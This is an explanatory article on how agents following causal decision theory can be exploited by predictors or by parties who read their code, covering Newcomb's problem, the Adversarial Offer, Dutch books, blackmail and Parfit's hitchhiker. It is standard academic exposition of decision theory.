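# How agents that reason causally can be exploited by those who predict them or read their code

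## Causal reasoning, predictors and what it means to be exploited

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. In most theories, the agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), weights those numbers by probability, and takes the act with the highest total (its expected utility). The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. A causal reasoner is an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). It considers only what each act would cause and holds everything else fixed.

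Reasoning causally is usually sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the aim as producing good outcomes rather than signs of them. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, but someone who wants heads on the second toss gains nothing by rigging the first. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls causal decision theory (CDT) the modern academic standard and notes that economists and statisticians use it under other names, though the paper goes on to attack it.

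A causal reasoner faces a difficulty when someone predicts its choice, or reads the code that will make it, and acts on that knowledge first. The agent's choice is then correlated with the other party's action but does not cause it, and a causal reasoner ignores such correlations when it weighs its options. Critics hold that this exposes the agent to losing bets, extortion and one-sided bargains. Defenders hold that the causal reasoner has made no mistake, or that it can take precautions.

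### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor whose forecasts of people's choices are almost certainly right forecast what the agent would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all this.

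| | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts. An onlooker who saw an agent take one box would therefore expect it to have a 99% chance of the million, which is worth $990,000. An onlooker who saw it take both boxes would expect a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, which are worth $990 and $10,010, or $11,000 in total. By this calculation, one-boxing looks far better.

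The causal reasoner, by contrast, holds that its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so it assigns the same probability p to the box being full whichever act it chooses. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. This is $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so the causal reasoner takes both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so the causal reasoner usually finds the opaque box empty and gets only $1,000.

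Neither calculation contains an error. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

### Where the two formulas part

The $990,000 answer belongs to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule that an agent should choose the act on whose performance it would expect the highest utility. Side by side, the two rules differ in a single term:

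EDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome, given the news that the agent does a. The "do" in the second line is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome if something outside set the act to a, changing only the act and its effects.

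MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the agent's disposition to its act, and another path runs from the disposition to the prediction. An evidential reasoner who supposes "I take one box" learns something about its own disposition, and through that about the prediction and the contents of the box. A causal reasoner cuts the arrow into the act before supposing anything, so the supposition tells it nothing about its disposition or the prediction. Philosophers have formulated CDT in several other ways, but they all recommend two-boxing in a case like this one.

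Yudkowsky and Soares show that the formulas give the same number whenever the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the things that matter. They can give different numbers when a correlation has some other source. A choice that involves such a correlation is a Newcomb-like problem, and the most obvious source of one is a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

An agent that follows EDT does not always earn more than one that reasons causally. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out with the same sums, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent. The causal reasoner smokes. On the usual reading, the evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so it gives up the $1,000 for no benefit. (Some defenders of EDT reply that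 the agent's craving is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds none.) Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), under which the agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or a predictor models it. They argue that such an agent would take one box and also smoke.

### Playing against a copy

The dispute needs neither boxes nor a mysterious being. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with no communication, each knowing that the other is identical. The payoffs to either agent are these:

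| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. A causal reasoner treats p as fixed, since its own move has no effect on the copy's. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth one point more at every value of p, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

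Critics object that the causal sum gives weight to two of the four cells even though they cannot occur. Identical deterministic programs in identical positions make the same move, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* traces the problem to the intervention, in which the agent imagines changing its own move while the copy's stays the same, although the two moves are necessarily equal. Causal decision theorists know this but reply that, whatever the copy is going to do, the agent is one point better off defecting.

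The philosopher David Lewis was among those not persuaded, and he also showed how close this game is to Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rewrote the prisoners' choice so that each can take a guaranteed thousand, and each receives a million if and only if the other doesn't take the thousand. Each prisoner then faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. Lewis thought that the best way to predict a person's choice is to make a replica of them, put it in the same situation and watch what it does, and that a sufficiently similar partner already serves as such a replica. The prediction can be made before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it.

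### Counterparties that predict and counterparties that read code

An ordinary predictor forecasts an agent's choices from its past behaviour, its background or the record of similar agents, with some rate of error. Someone who has the agent's program is much better placed to predict it. If the program is deterministic, they can run it on the situation the agent is about to face and see what it chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, conclude that a seller who knows a deterministic buyer's source code can predict the buyer perfectly, however the buyer reasons.

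This is a remote possibility for humans, but less remote for software. MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), and they expect such systems to face Newcomb-like problems often. A transparent agent is one whose program or disposition others can at least partly read.

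Two agents can also read each other's code, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem never sees the prediction. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies games in which each player's move is a program that receives the other's source code before it acts, so it can base its action on the opponent's whole strategy. Large language models already write programs for such games, including some that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Transparency may therefore help an agent as well as harm it, because a counterparty who can anticipate the agent by reading its code may also be able to verify that it will cooperate.

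### How good the prediction has to be

The two formulas conflict in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Stories about the problem tend to feature a nearly infallible predictor, which makes it easy to dismiss. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's verdict that it is science fiction which no real person will ever face. If the predictor's accuracy is q, then by the evidential sum one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal at q = 0.5005, so the theories conflict whenever the predictor is more accurate than that.

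In Lewis's general form, the conflict begins once the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. The closer the prizes are in size, the more accurate the predictor must be. In the game against a copy, defecting adds 1 to the agent's payoff and the other side's cooperation adds 2, so r is one half and the threshold is 75%. Soares and Fallenstein mention an imperfect copy that makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. Against this copy, cooperating has an evidential value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2, but the causal reasoner still defects.

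People are predictable enough to meet low accuracy thresholds. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played some 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Players who chose at random would have given it no edge. Neal argues that somebody could set up a genuine Newcomb problem today by using statistical patterns in who chooses what, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts. Neal advises taking both boxes in every version that is feasible today.

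The predictor also needs more than a good average record. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the participants know about their own habits or the course of their deliberation should change their estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right. Suppose a predictor relies on age and schooling, and the agent has since read several books on decision theory. The agent could then reasonably doubt that the predictor's average accuracy applies to it.

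*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what agents earn. It considers how much the probability of a two-boxing forecast would change if everyone's decision theory were set to CDT rather than EDT. In Sjölander's model, causal reasoners end up richer if that change is smaller than the ratio of the prizes, which is 0.001 with the usual sums, and evidential reasoners end up richer if it is larger. A forecast based only on what sort of person one-boxes would not change if the agent reasoned differently, so a causal reasoner loses nothing to it. Causal reasoners lose money to forecasts that track the reasoning itself, which a party who can run the agent's code is able to make.

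### Four ways of doing badly

An agent can end up with less than another agent would, even if no one has exploited it. The literature contains four different complaints against causal reasoners, and some are more serious than others.

The mildest form of exploitation is missing a gain. In Newcomb's problem, the causal reasoner gains $1,000 where a one-boxer would have gained $1 million, but the predictor takes nothing from it. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied for the two-boxers that the riches were reserved for the irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who are critics of CDT, concede that for any theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following a rival theory, so no theory can promise the highest payoff everywhere. The point lost against a copy is also a missed gain. Sometimes another party captures the missed gain, as when a bargainer who foresees that the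 agent will accept very little holds out for nearly everything.

A voluntary loss is worse than a missed gain, because the agent could have declined and lost nothing. Somebody who pays $1 for a box that holds 75 cents on average loses 25 cents in expectation. Newcomb's problem does not produce such losses. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a causal reasoner may well foresee the empty box, and will then refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. They also give a practical reason to worry more about voluntary losses than about missed gains. Few people have a motive to offer strangers a million dollars, but anyone who can sell an agent overpriced boxes has a motive to find that agent.

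An expected loss is open to dispute because the two camps compute expectations differently. A causal reasoner might buy the box that an onlooker values at 75 cents and maintain that it was a bargain by the causal formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a certain loss the more convincing charge because it leaves no probabilities to disagree about. The usual way to show a certain loss is a Dutch book, a set of offers that the agent accepts one by one and that together cost it money whatever happens. Some causal decision theorists reject the argument's premise that a bad result over a series of choices counts against the rule behind each choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common contrary view that a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is.

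Someone may threaten an agent only because it would give in. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has an agent's source code and a computer virus that would crash the market. The researcher will release the virus only when sure that the agent will pay to keep it from going off. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so the causal reasoner pays. This is not a voluntary loss in the sense above, because by then the agent loses something whatever it does. But if the researcher had foreseen a refusal, there would have been no virus and the agent would have kept all its money. The agent's readiness to pay brings about the threat, even though paying is sensible once the demand arrives.

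## The argument that a predictor can sell a causal reasoner a losing bet

Critics can use Newcomb's problem to argue that a causal reasoner ends up poorer than it could have been, but nobody in the problem takes anything from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which somebody does. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller who can predict a buyer fairly well offers him a purchase that he is free to refuse. A buyer who reasons causally accepts, and the seller profits at his expense even though he knows exactly how the offer works.

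Two boxes cost $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer is neutral about risk, so he judges a purchase by its average result, and he has no coin or other source of randomness that she could not foresee. Her prediction settles what the boxes hold:

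| Seller predicted that he would buy | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Nothing | $3 | $3 |

### What each side expects to gain

The box the buyer takes holds money only if the seller failed to predict that he would take it, which happens a quarter of the time. She collects $1 on every sale and gives up $3 in one sale out of four on average, so her expected gain per sale is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25, which is also the buyer's expected loss. An evidential reasoner uses the same probability to calculate his expected payoff, so he doesn't buy a box.

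The causal reasoner does a different sum. The 25% is the probability that a box is full given that he buys it, but buying a box does nothing to its contents. He wants the probability that it is full already. Let p1 be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, p2 his probability that she predicted box 2, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. These cover every possibility, so they add up to 1. The table then gives:

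Chance that box 1 is full = p0 + p2

Chance that box 2 is full = p0 + p1

The two chances add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 and so is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have, by the buyer's own estimate, a 50% or better chance of holding $3. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys.

Suppose he feels drawn to box 1 and thinks the seller has probably noticed. He might set p1 at 0.6, p2 at 0.3 and p0 at 0.1. Box 1 then has a 40% chance of being full and is worth 20 cents more than its price. Box 2 has a 70% chance of being full and is worth $1.10 more than its price, so he switches to box 2. If the seller predicts as accurately as they both believe, there is a 75% chance that she foresaw the switch too.

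A causal reasoner knows from the seller's record that a box he takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, but his formula doesn't use that figure until he has chosen. In an online exchange, *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, one commenter multiplies 0.25 by $3 and objects that the causal reasoner would refuse to pay $1 for 75 cents. The reply is that 75 cents is the evidential value of a box, which assumes that the buyer takes it.

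Once he has paid, he does use it. He has now seen which box he took, so he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than a dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he could have foreseen this regret before he paid. (The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, that their buyer acts on the probabilities he held before he began to deliberate, which is not how every version of CDT works.)

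There is a case for buying. If the buyer is about to decline, the seller has probably predicted that and filled both boxes. Each box then has at least a 75% chance of holding $3, so it is worth at least $1.25 more than its price. The evidential reasoner who keeps his dollar has usually passed up two full boxes. To a causal reasoner, that looks as foolish as leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

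### How little accuracy the seller needs

The scheme works even if the seller's accuracy is much less than 75%. A causal reasoner always buys one of the boxes, so a seller who chose at random which box to leave empty would be right half the time. Suppose her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, and she puts x dollars in the box she expects him not to buy. The buyer thinks at least one box has a 50% or better chance of being full, so he is sure to buy if x is more than $2. The seller pays out x with probability 1/2 − ε, so she profits on average if (1/2 − ε) × x is less than the $1 price. This requires x to be less than $2/(1 − 2ε). If ε is above zero, some x always meets both conditions.

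At 55% accuracy, ε is 0.05 and the upper limit is $2/0.9, or about $2.22. The seller might use $2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1, which is 5 cents, and the seller expects to gain $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, which is 5.5 cents. Each thinks the sale a good one. After a thousand of them, the seller can expect to be about $55 richer and the buyer $55 poorer. The same sums for other levels of accuracy are these:

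| Seller's accuracy | Sums that work | Sum she uses | Buyer expects to gain at least | Seller expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2 to $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.05 | $0.055 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | $3 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | $6 | $2.00 | $0.40 |

In Newcomb's problem, the prizes determine how accurate the predictor must be for the two theories to disagree. Here the seller chooses the prize, so she can set it to suit her accuracy. If she has read the code of a deterministic buyer and never errs, the prize has no upper limit. She could put $1,000 in the other box every time without losing it, and the buyer would be certain to lose his dollar.

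Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. Suppose an opponent wins 55% of the decisive rounds against a certain player, and she offers to pay him $1.10 whenever he wins and take $1 whenever he loses. Whatever he believes about her next move, at least one of his moves seems at least as likely to win as to lose, so if he reasons causally he should accept. But he loses an average of 5.5 cents per decisive round.

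The seller's predictive advantage must hold for this particular buyer, as in Neal's condition for a genuine Newcomb problem. An evidential reasoner with good reason to doubt that it does might also buy a box.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A loss on average is open to dispute, so Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a way to make the loss certain without assuming perfect prediction. One idea is to sell the box and then offer to take it back for a small fee, since the buyer will by then think it overpriced. But a buyer who knows about the refund in advance may foresee using it and not buy in the first place, so Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the sale instead.

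In this version, the buyer knows on Monday that he will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday and that the seller made her prediction on Sunday. She tells him that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict his answer, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict rather than a choice to make, and he assigns probabilities to it as he would to any other event. He knows that he will buy one of the boxes, though perhaps not which, and that whichever he buys will have only a 25% chance of holding $3. He therefore expects to lose 25 cents if he goes ahead (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Canceling costs only 20 cents, so he pays to cancel.

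The buyer has lost 20 cents, whatever the boxes contain. He could have refused both Monday's and Tuesday's offers and been certain to keep all his money. Anyone who defends Tuesday's purchase as a good deal has to explain why the buyer pays to avoid it.

A Dutch book, strictly defined, requires that the person offering the bets know no more than the agent accepting them. The seller's bets don't meet this definition because she knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them closed to the seller, who never looks inside. The calculations stay the same.

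They blame the buyer's expected use of CDT on Tuesday. Given what he will do then, paying on Monday is sensible. An evidential reasoner who knew he would reason causally the next day would also pay, and the seller, who expects to make 25 cents from a sale, would rather he didn't. The buyer is like a gambler who pays for a longer taxi ride to avoid the casino, which is worth the fare only because he would otherwise gamble.

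Defenders of CDT can point out that changing one's mind is not always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would take both boxes afterwards, because it could no longer affect what goes into the opaque box. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, evidential reasoners would commit to one-boxing beforehand but take both boxes once they had seen the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The prediction was made on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. He values the purchase differently only because it has become his present choice.

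Other decision theories can also be inconsistent over time. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief used to charge CDT with this inconsistency, every theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is inconsistent in a similar way. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about judging a theory by a series of decisions, and note that a reader who rejects all such cases must still deal with the original offer, which involves only one decision.

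### Why this is worse than losing at Newcomb's problem

A two-boxer who comes away with $1,000 can fairly tell critics that the opaque box was empty, so $1,000 was the most that anyone in that position could have got. A buyer who has just opened an empty box has no such defence, because he would have been better off keeping his dollar. Refusing costs nothing whatever the seller predicted, and a causal reasoner is also free to refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore regard the loss as voluntary.

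The Adversarial Offer also has more practical importance than Newcomb's problem. A person could be convinced that one-boxing is rational and still live by CDT, because the chance of ever meeting Newcomb's predictor is so small that the expected loss from being wrong is close to zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Adversarial Offer, because sellers have a motive to seek out causal reasoners, whichever decision theory the sellers themselves follow. A seller can also repeat the offer the next day.

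Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but say this only "to some extent" of the version with an opt-out. They accept that some substantially modified version of CDT might escape the counterexample. The argument also depends on assumptions about risk and randomness, which much of the defence of causal reasoning attacks.

### Death in Damascus and later cases

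The idea of a predictor whom the agent cannot outrun is much older than the offer of a losing bet. Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought it into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, as the case known as *Death in Damascus*. They noted that a version of the story appears in a 1934 play by Somerset Maugham and is undoubtedly much older. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

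Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book lists the city where he will be. If he expects to stay in Damascus, he has strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. Once he is set on Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. The Adversarial Offer has the same instability, since whichever box the buyer is about to take looks like the wrong one. But the man in the story has no safe third choice and nobody profits from his confusion, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer added a seller who charges for the boxes and let the buyer decline.

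Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a repeated version. In each round, a player says "zero" or "one" or leaves, and a near-perfect predictor forecasts the answer. If the forecast is right, the player loses 1 point and plays again. If it is wrong, the player wins 3 points and the game ends. An evidential reasoner loses a few rounds and then leaves. A causal reasoner always gives one of the two answers at least a 50% chance of beating the forecast, so the next round always looks worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. It therefore keeps playing, even if it has lost every round so far and accepts that the predictor forecasts other players perfectly. This calculation considers each round separately, and a causal reasoner that looked ahead and saw a long run of defeats might leave at the start, much as the buyer pays on Monday.

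The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, found a different way to guarantee a loss by adding side bets to Death in Damascus. The agent is equally likely to stay or to run. As part of the same choice, it may pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. Its causal calculation gives it a 50% chance of surviving, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and it accepts. As soon as it has acted, and before it learns anything more, a bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now thinks survival very unlikely, so it accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel out. The agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, so it loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

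Demski's bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not the agent took the first, so foresight does not protect the agent, though it would protect a buyer who could return a box for a fee. The agent would still take the second bet if it turned down the first, so by its own reckoning it gains from taking both. Demski also reaches a broader conclusion than Oesterheld and Conitzer, that any method of working out what an act would lead to should agree with the ordinary conditional probabilities, at least for acts the agent has some chance of taking. The amount a bookmaker can extract shrinks in proportion to that chance. Demski was unsure how much weight Dutch books deserve, and later replaced this argument with a more general one in which the agent buys a bet before its decision and sells it back at half price while deciding.

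Ahmed had published a Dutch book of this kind in 2014. Schwarz sets it out in *A dutch book against CDT?* under the name Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor forecast that it would press, and earns it $1 if the predictor forecast that it would not. The agent may then bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. The bet is good if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. But an agent that presses the button and then bets loses $0.50 whether the forecast was right (−$1 + $0.50) or wrong ($1 − $1.50), when it could have lost nothing by doing neither.

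An agent that expects to accept the bet presses the button only if it believes the predictor is more likely than not to have forecast a press. Schwarz argues that a causal reasoner who deliberates properly will not end up with this belief. The Adversarial Offer is a stronger case in this respect because it needs no such starting belief. Whatever probabilities the buyer assigns, the expected-value calculation favours buying one box or the other.

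The philosopher Jack Spencer makes a related argument that doesn't rely on a loss. In the Frustrater, a case he devised with Ian Wells, an agent may take an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take one of the boxes, the other box holds all $100. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take the envelope, each box holds $50. The causal values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. The causal reasoner therefore passes over the envelope and usually gets nothing.

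Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, adds an earlier choice. The agent can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. An agent that knows it follows CDT expects almost nothing in Room 2 if the predictor is nearly perfect. In Spencer's example with a less reliable predictor, it expects $26. Either way, it takes the $35, though it could have entered Room 2 and taken $40. Spencer holds that a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from its own future choices, so it never prefers a choice that can only yield $35 to one in which it knows that a particular option yields $40. Spencer faults the agent's disposition to take a box and, like Oesterheld and Conitzer, finds no fault with the first choice, given what the agent will do next.

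Spencer does not think that exploitability by itself refutes CDT, because an agent at two different times can resemble two prisoners who each choose rationally but do badly together. The case against CDT rests instead on the principle about guaranteed sums, which causalists have less reason to reject. Some philosophers also dispute the intuition in favour of the envelope. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) shows that a risk-averse causal reasoner can take the envelope. Some philosophers would like to take the envelope here and both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but *Newcomb, Frustrated* (Borchert and Spencer) combines the two problems to show how difficult it is to defend both choices.

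In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, the causal reasoner turns down a free $1,000. One of two boxes holds $1 million. Five minutes ago, a brain scan indicated which box the agent would end up taking, and the organisers put the million in the other. The agent may take either box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect where the million is or which box the agent will finally take.

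The causal values of the two boxes add up to $1 million, so taking the better one now looks to be worth at least $500,000. If the agent waits, it has to predict its own later choice, which will almost certainly be the empty box. With a scan that is right 99% of the time, waiting is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The causal reasoner therefore refuses the $1,000, as it would with any scan that is more than 50.1% accurate.

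Unlike Spencer, Ahmed doesn't need to assume that the agent knows it will follow CDT later. The trouble comes from valuing an act differently when it is a present option than when it is something one will do in five minutes. The same shift makes the agent see the purchase in the Adversarial Offer as a good deal on Tuesday but as a loss on Monday. Defenders of CDT often complain that one-boxers give up a free $1,000 that makes no difference to whether they get the million, and Ahmed remarks that this complaint applies equally to the causal reasoner here.

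## The argument that a causal reasoner loses in blackmail, promises and bargaining

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer loses money by accepting something he could have refused. A causal reasoner can also do badly when it has no such chance to refuse. Someone who foresees how it will respond to a threat, a request or a tough demand can choose their move accordingly. By the time the causal reasoner decides, the other party has already moved, so the reasoner takes that move as given and picks the best response. Critics object that the other party made the move because they foresaw this response.

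### Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call their story of the researcher and the computer virus Counterfactual Blackmail. The crash would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, and the agent can prevent it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within 24 hours of the virus's release. A causal reasoner therefore pays the $100 million, but the researcher would never have threatened an agent whose code showed that it would refuse.

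The threat is risky for the researcher too. If the agent pays with probability q, the researcher's expected gain is q × $100 million − (1 − q) × $150 million. This is positive only if q is above 60%, and a cautious researcher would want q to be higher still. Even an agent that refused at random half the time would therefore be a bad target.

Two formulas show where critics think the causal reasoner's choice goes wrong. Let m be the other party's move, and let π be the agent's policy, a plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation.

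Choosing an act once m has happened: pick the a that maximises U(m, a)

Choosing a policy in advance: pick the π that maximises U(m(π), π(m(π)))

m(π) is the move that the other party makes if it foresees π. A causal reasoner that has received the demand treats m as a constant, so it compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, whereas an agent that chooses a policy lets m vary and compares losing $100 million with losing nothing. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chose policies would refuse to pay. The loss therefore comes partly from deciding only after the demand has arrived, and not just from reasoning causally.

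A real blackmailer would sometimes misjudge a victim. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this in a smaller case, Mechanical Blackmail, in which a program will publish a secret, costing both sides $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer threatens every agent that would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those that would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. If e is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even after it has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that it will lose $1,000,000. If e is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the FDT agent pays.

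Refusing and paying cost the same when the error rate equals the demand divided by the damage. This rate is one in a thousand in Mechanical Blackmail but two in three in Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher asks for $100 million to prevent a loss of $150 million. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger when the demand is large relative to the damage. This argument doesn't apply to a blackmailer who threatens everybody without predicting how they will respond, because refusers then get as many threats as payers. An FDT agent would pay this blackmailer, as a causal reasoner would.

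In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz tests the argument on a modest demand. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 would keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse seldom get such demands, but "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" for you, because you have already got one.

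Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but disputes that refusers simply do better. Among agents that have received a demand, those that pay do far better. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes agents that never received a demand because they would have refused. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should make this wider comparison, but denies that it shows what is rational once a demand has arrived. The wider comparison matters for whether others can exploit causal reasoners, since a careful blackmailer picks victims by how they will respond.

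Evidential reasoners also pay in Counterfactual Blackmail and Mechanical Blackmail, and they pay in at least one case where causal reasoners refuse. One such case is Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, in which the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher truthfully explains all this in the request.

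An evidential reasoner that receives the request sees paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays. It therefore hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases with no scandal. A causal reasoner is safer in this case because it ignores the correlation between paying and having no scandal. Paying can't affect whether there is a scandal, so it keeps its money.

### Promises

A causal reasoner can also lose because someone foresees its behaviour and declines to help. The best-known example is from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A driver who can't lie convincingly breaks down in the desert at midnight and offers a stranger a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. If the driver never acts against their own interests, they can't sincerely promise to pay, so the stranger refuses and the driver does worse by their own standard. Parfit used the story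 to criticise a theory of self-interest.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the decision problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay $1,000 from a cash machine there. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once a causal reasoner is safely in the city, paying the driver would bring it no benefit, so it would keep the $1,000. It can work this out while it is still in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves without it. If the driver is equally likely to misjudge honest and dishonest agents, the expected losses are these:

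| What the agent would do in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gets a lift and pays $1,000 | Dies, losing $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Keep the money | Dies, losing $1,000,000 | Gets a free lift | $990,000 |

The driver can be far less accurate than this. With these sums, an agent that would pay does better as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. The article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point about a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces. Such a driver might ask the traveller whether it is thinking one thing now but knows it will think another in the city, and watch its face as it answers.

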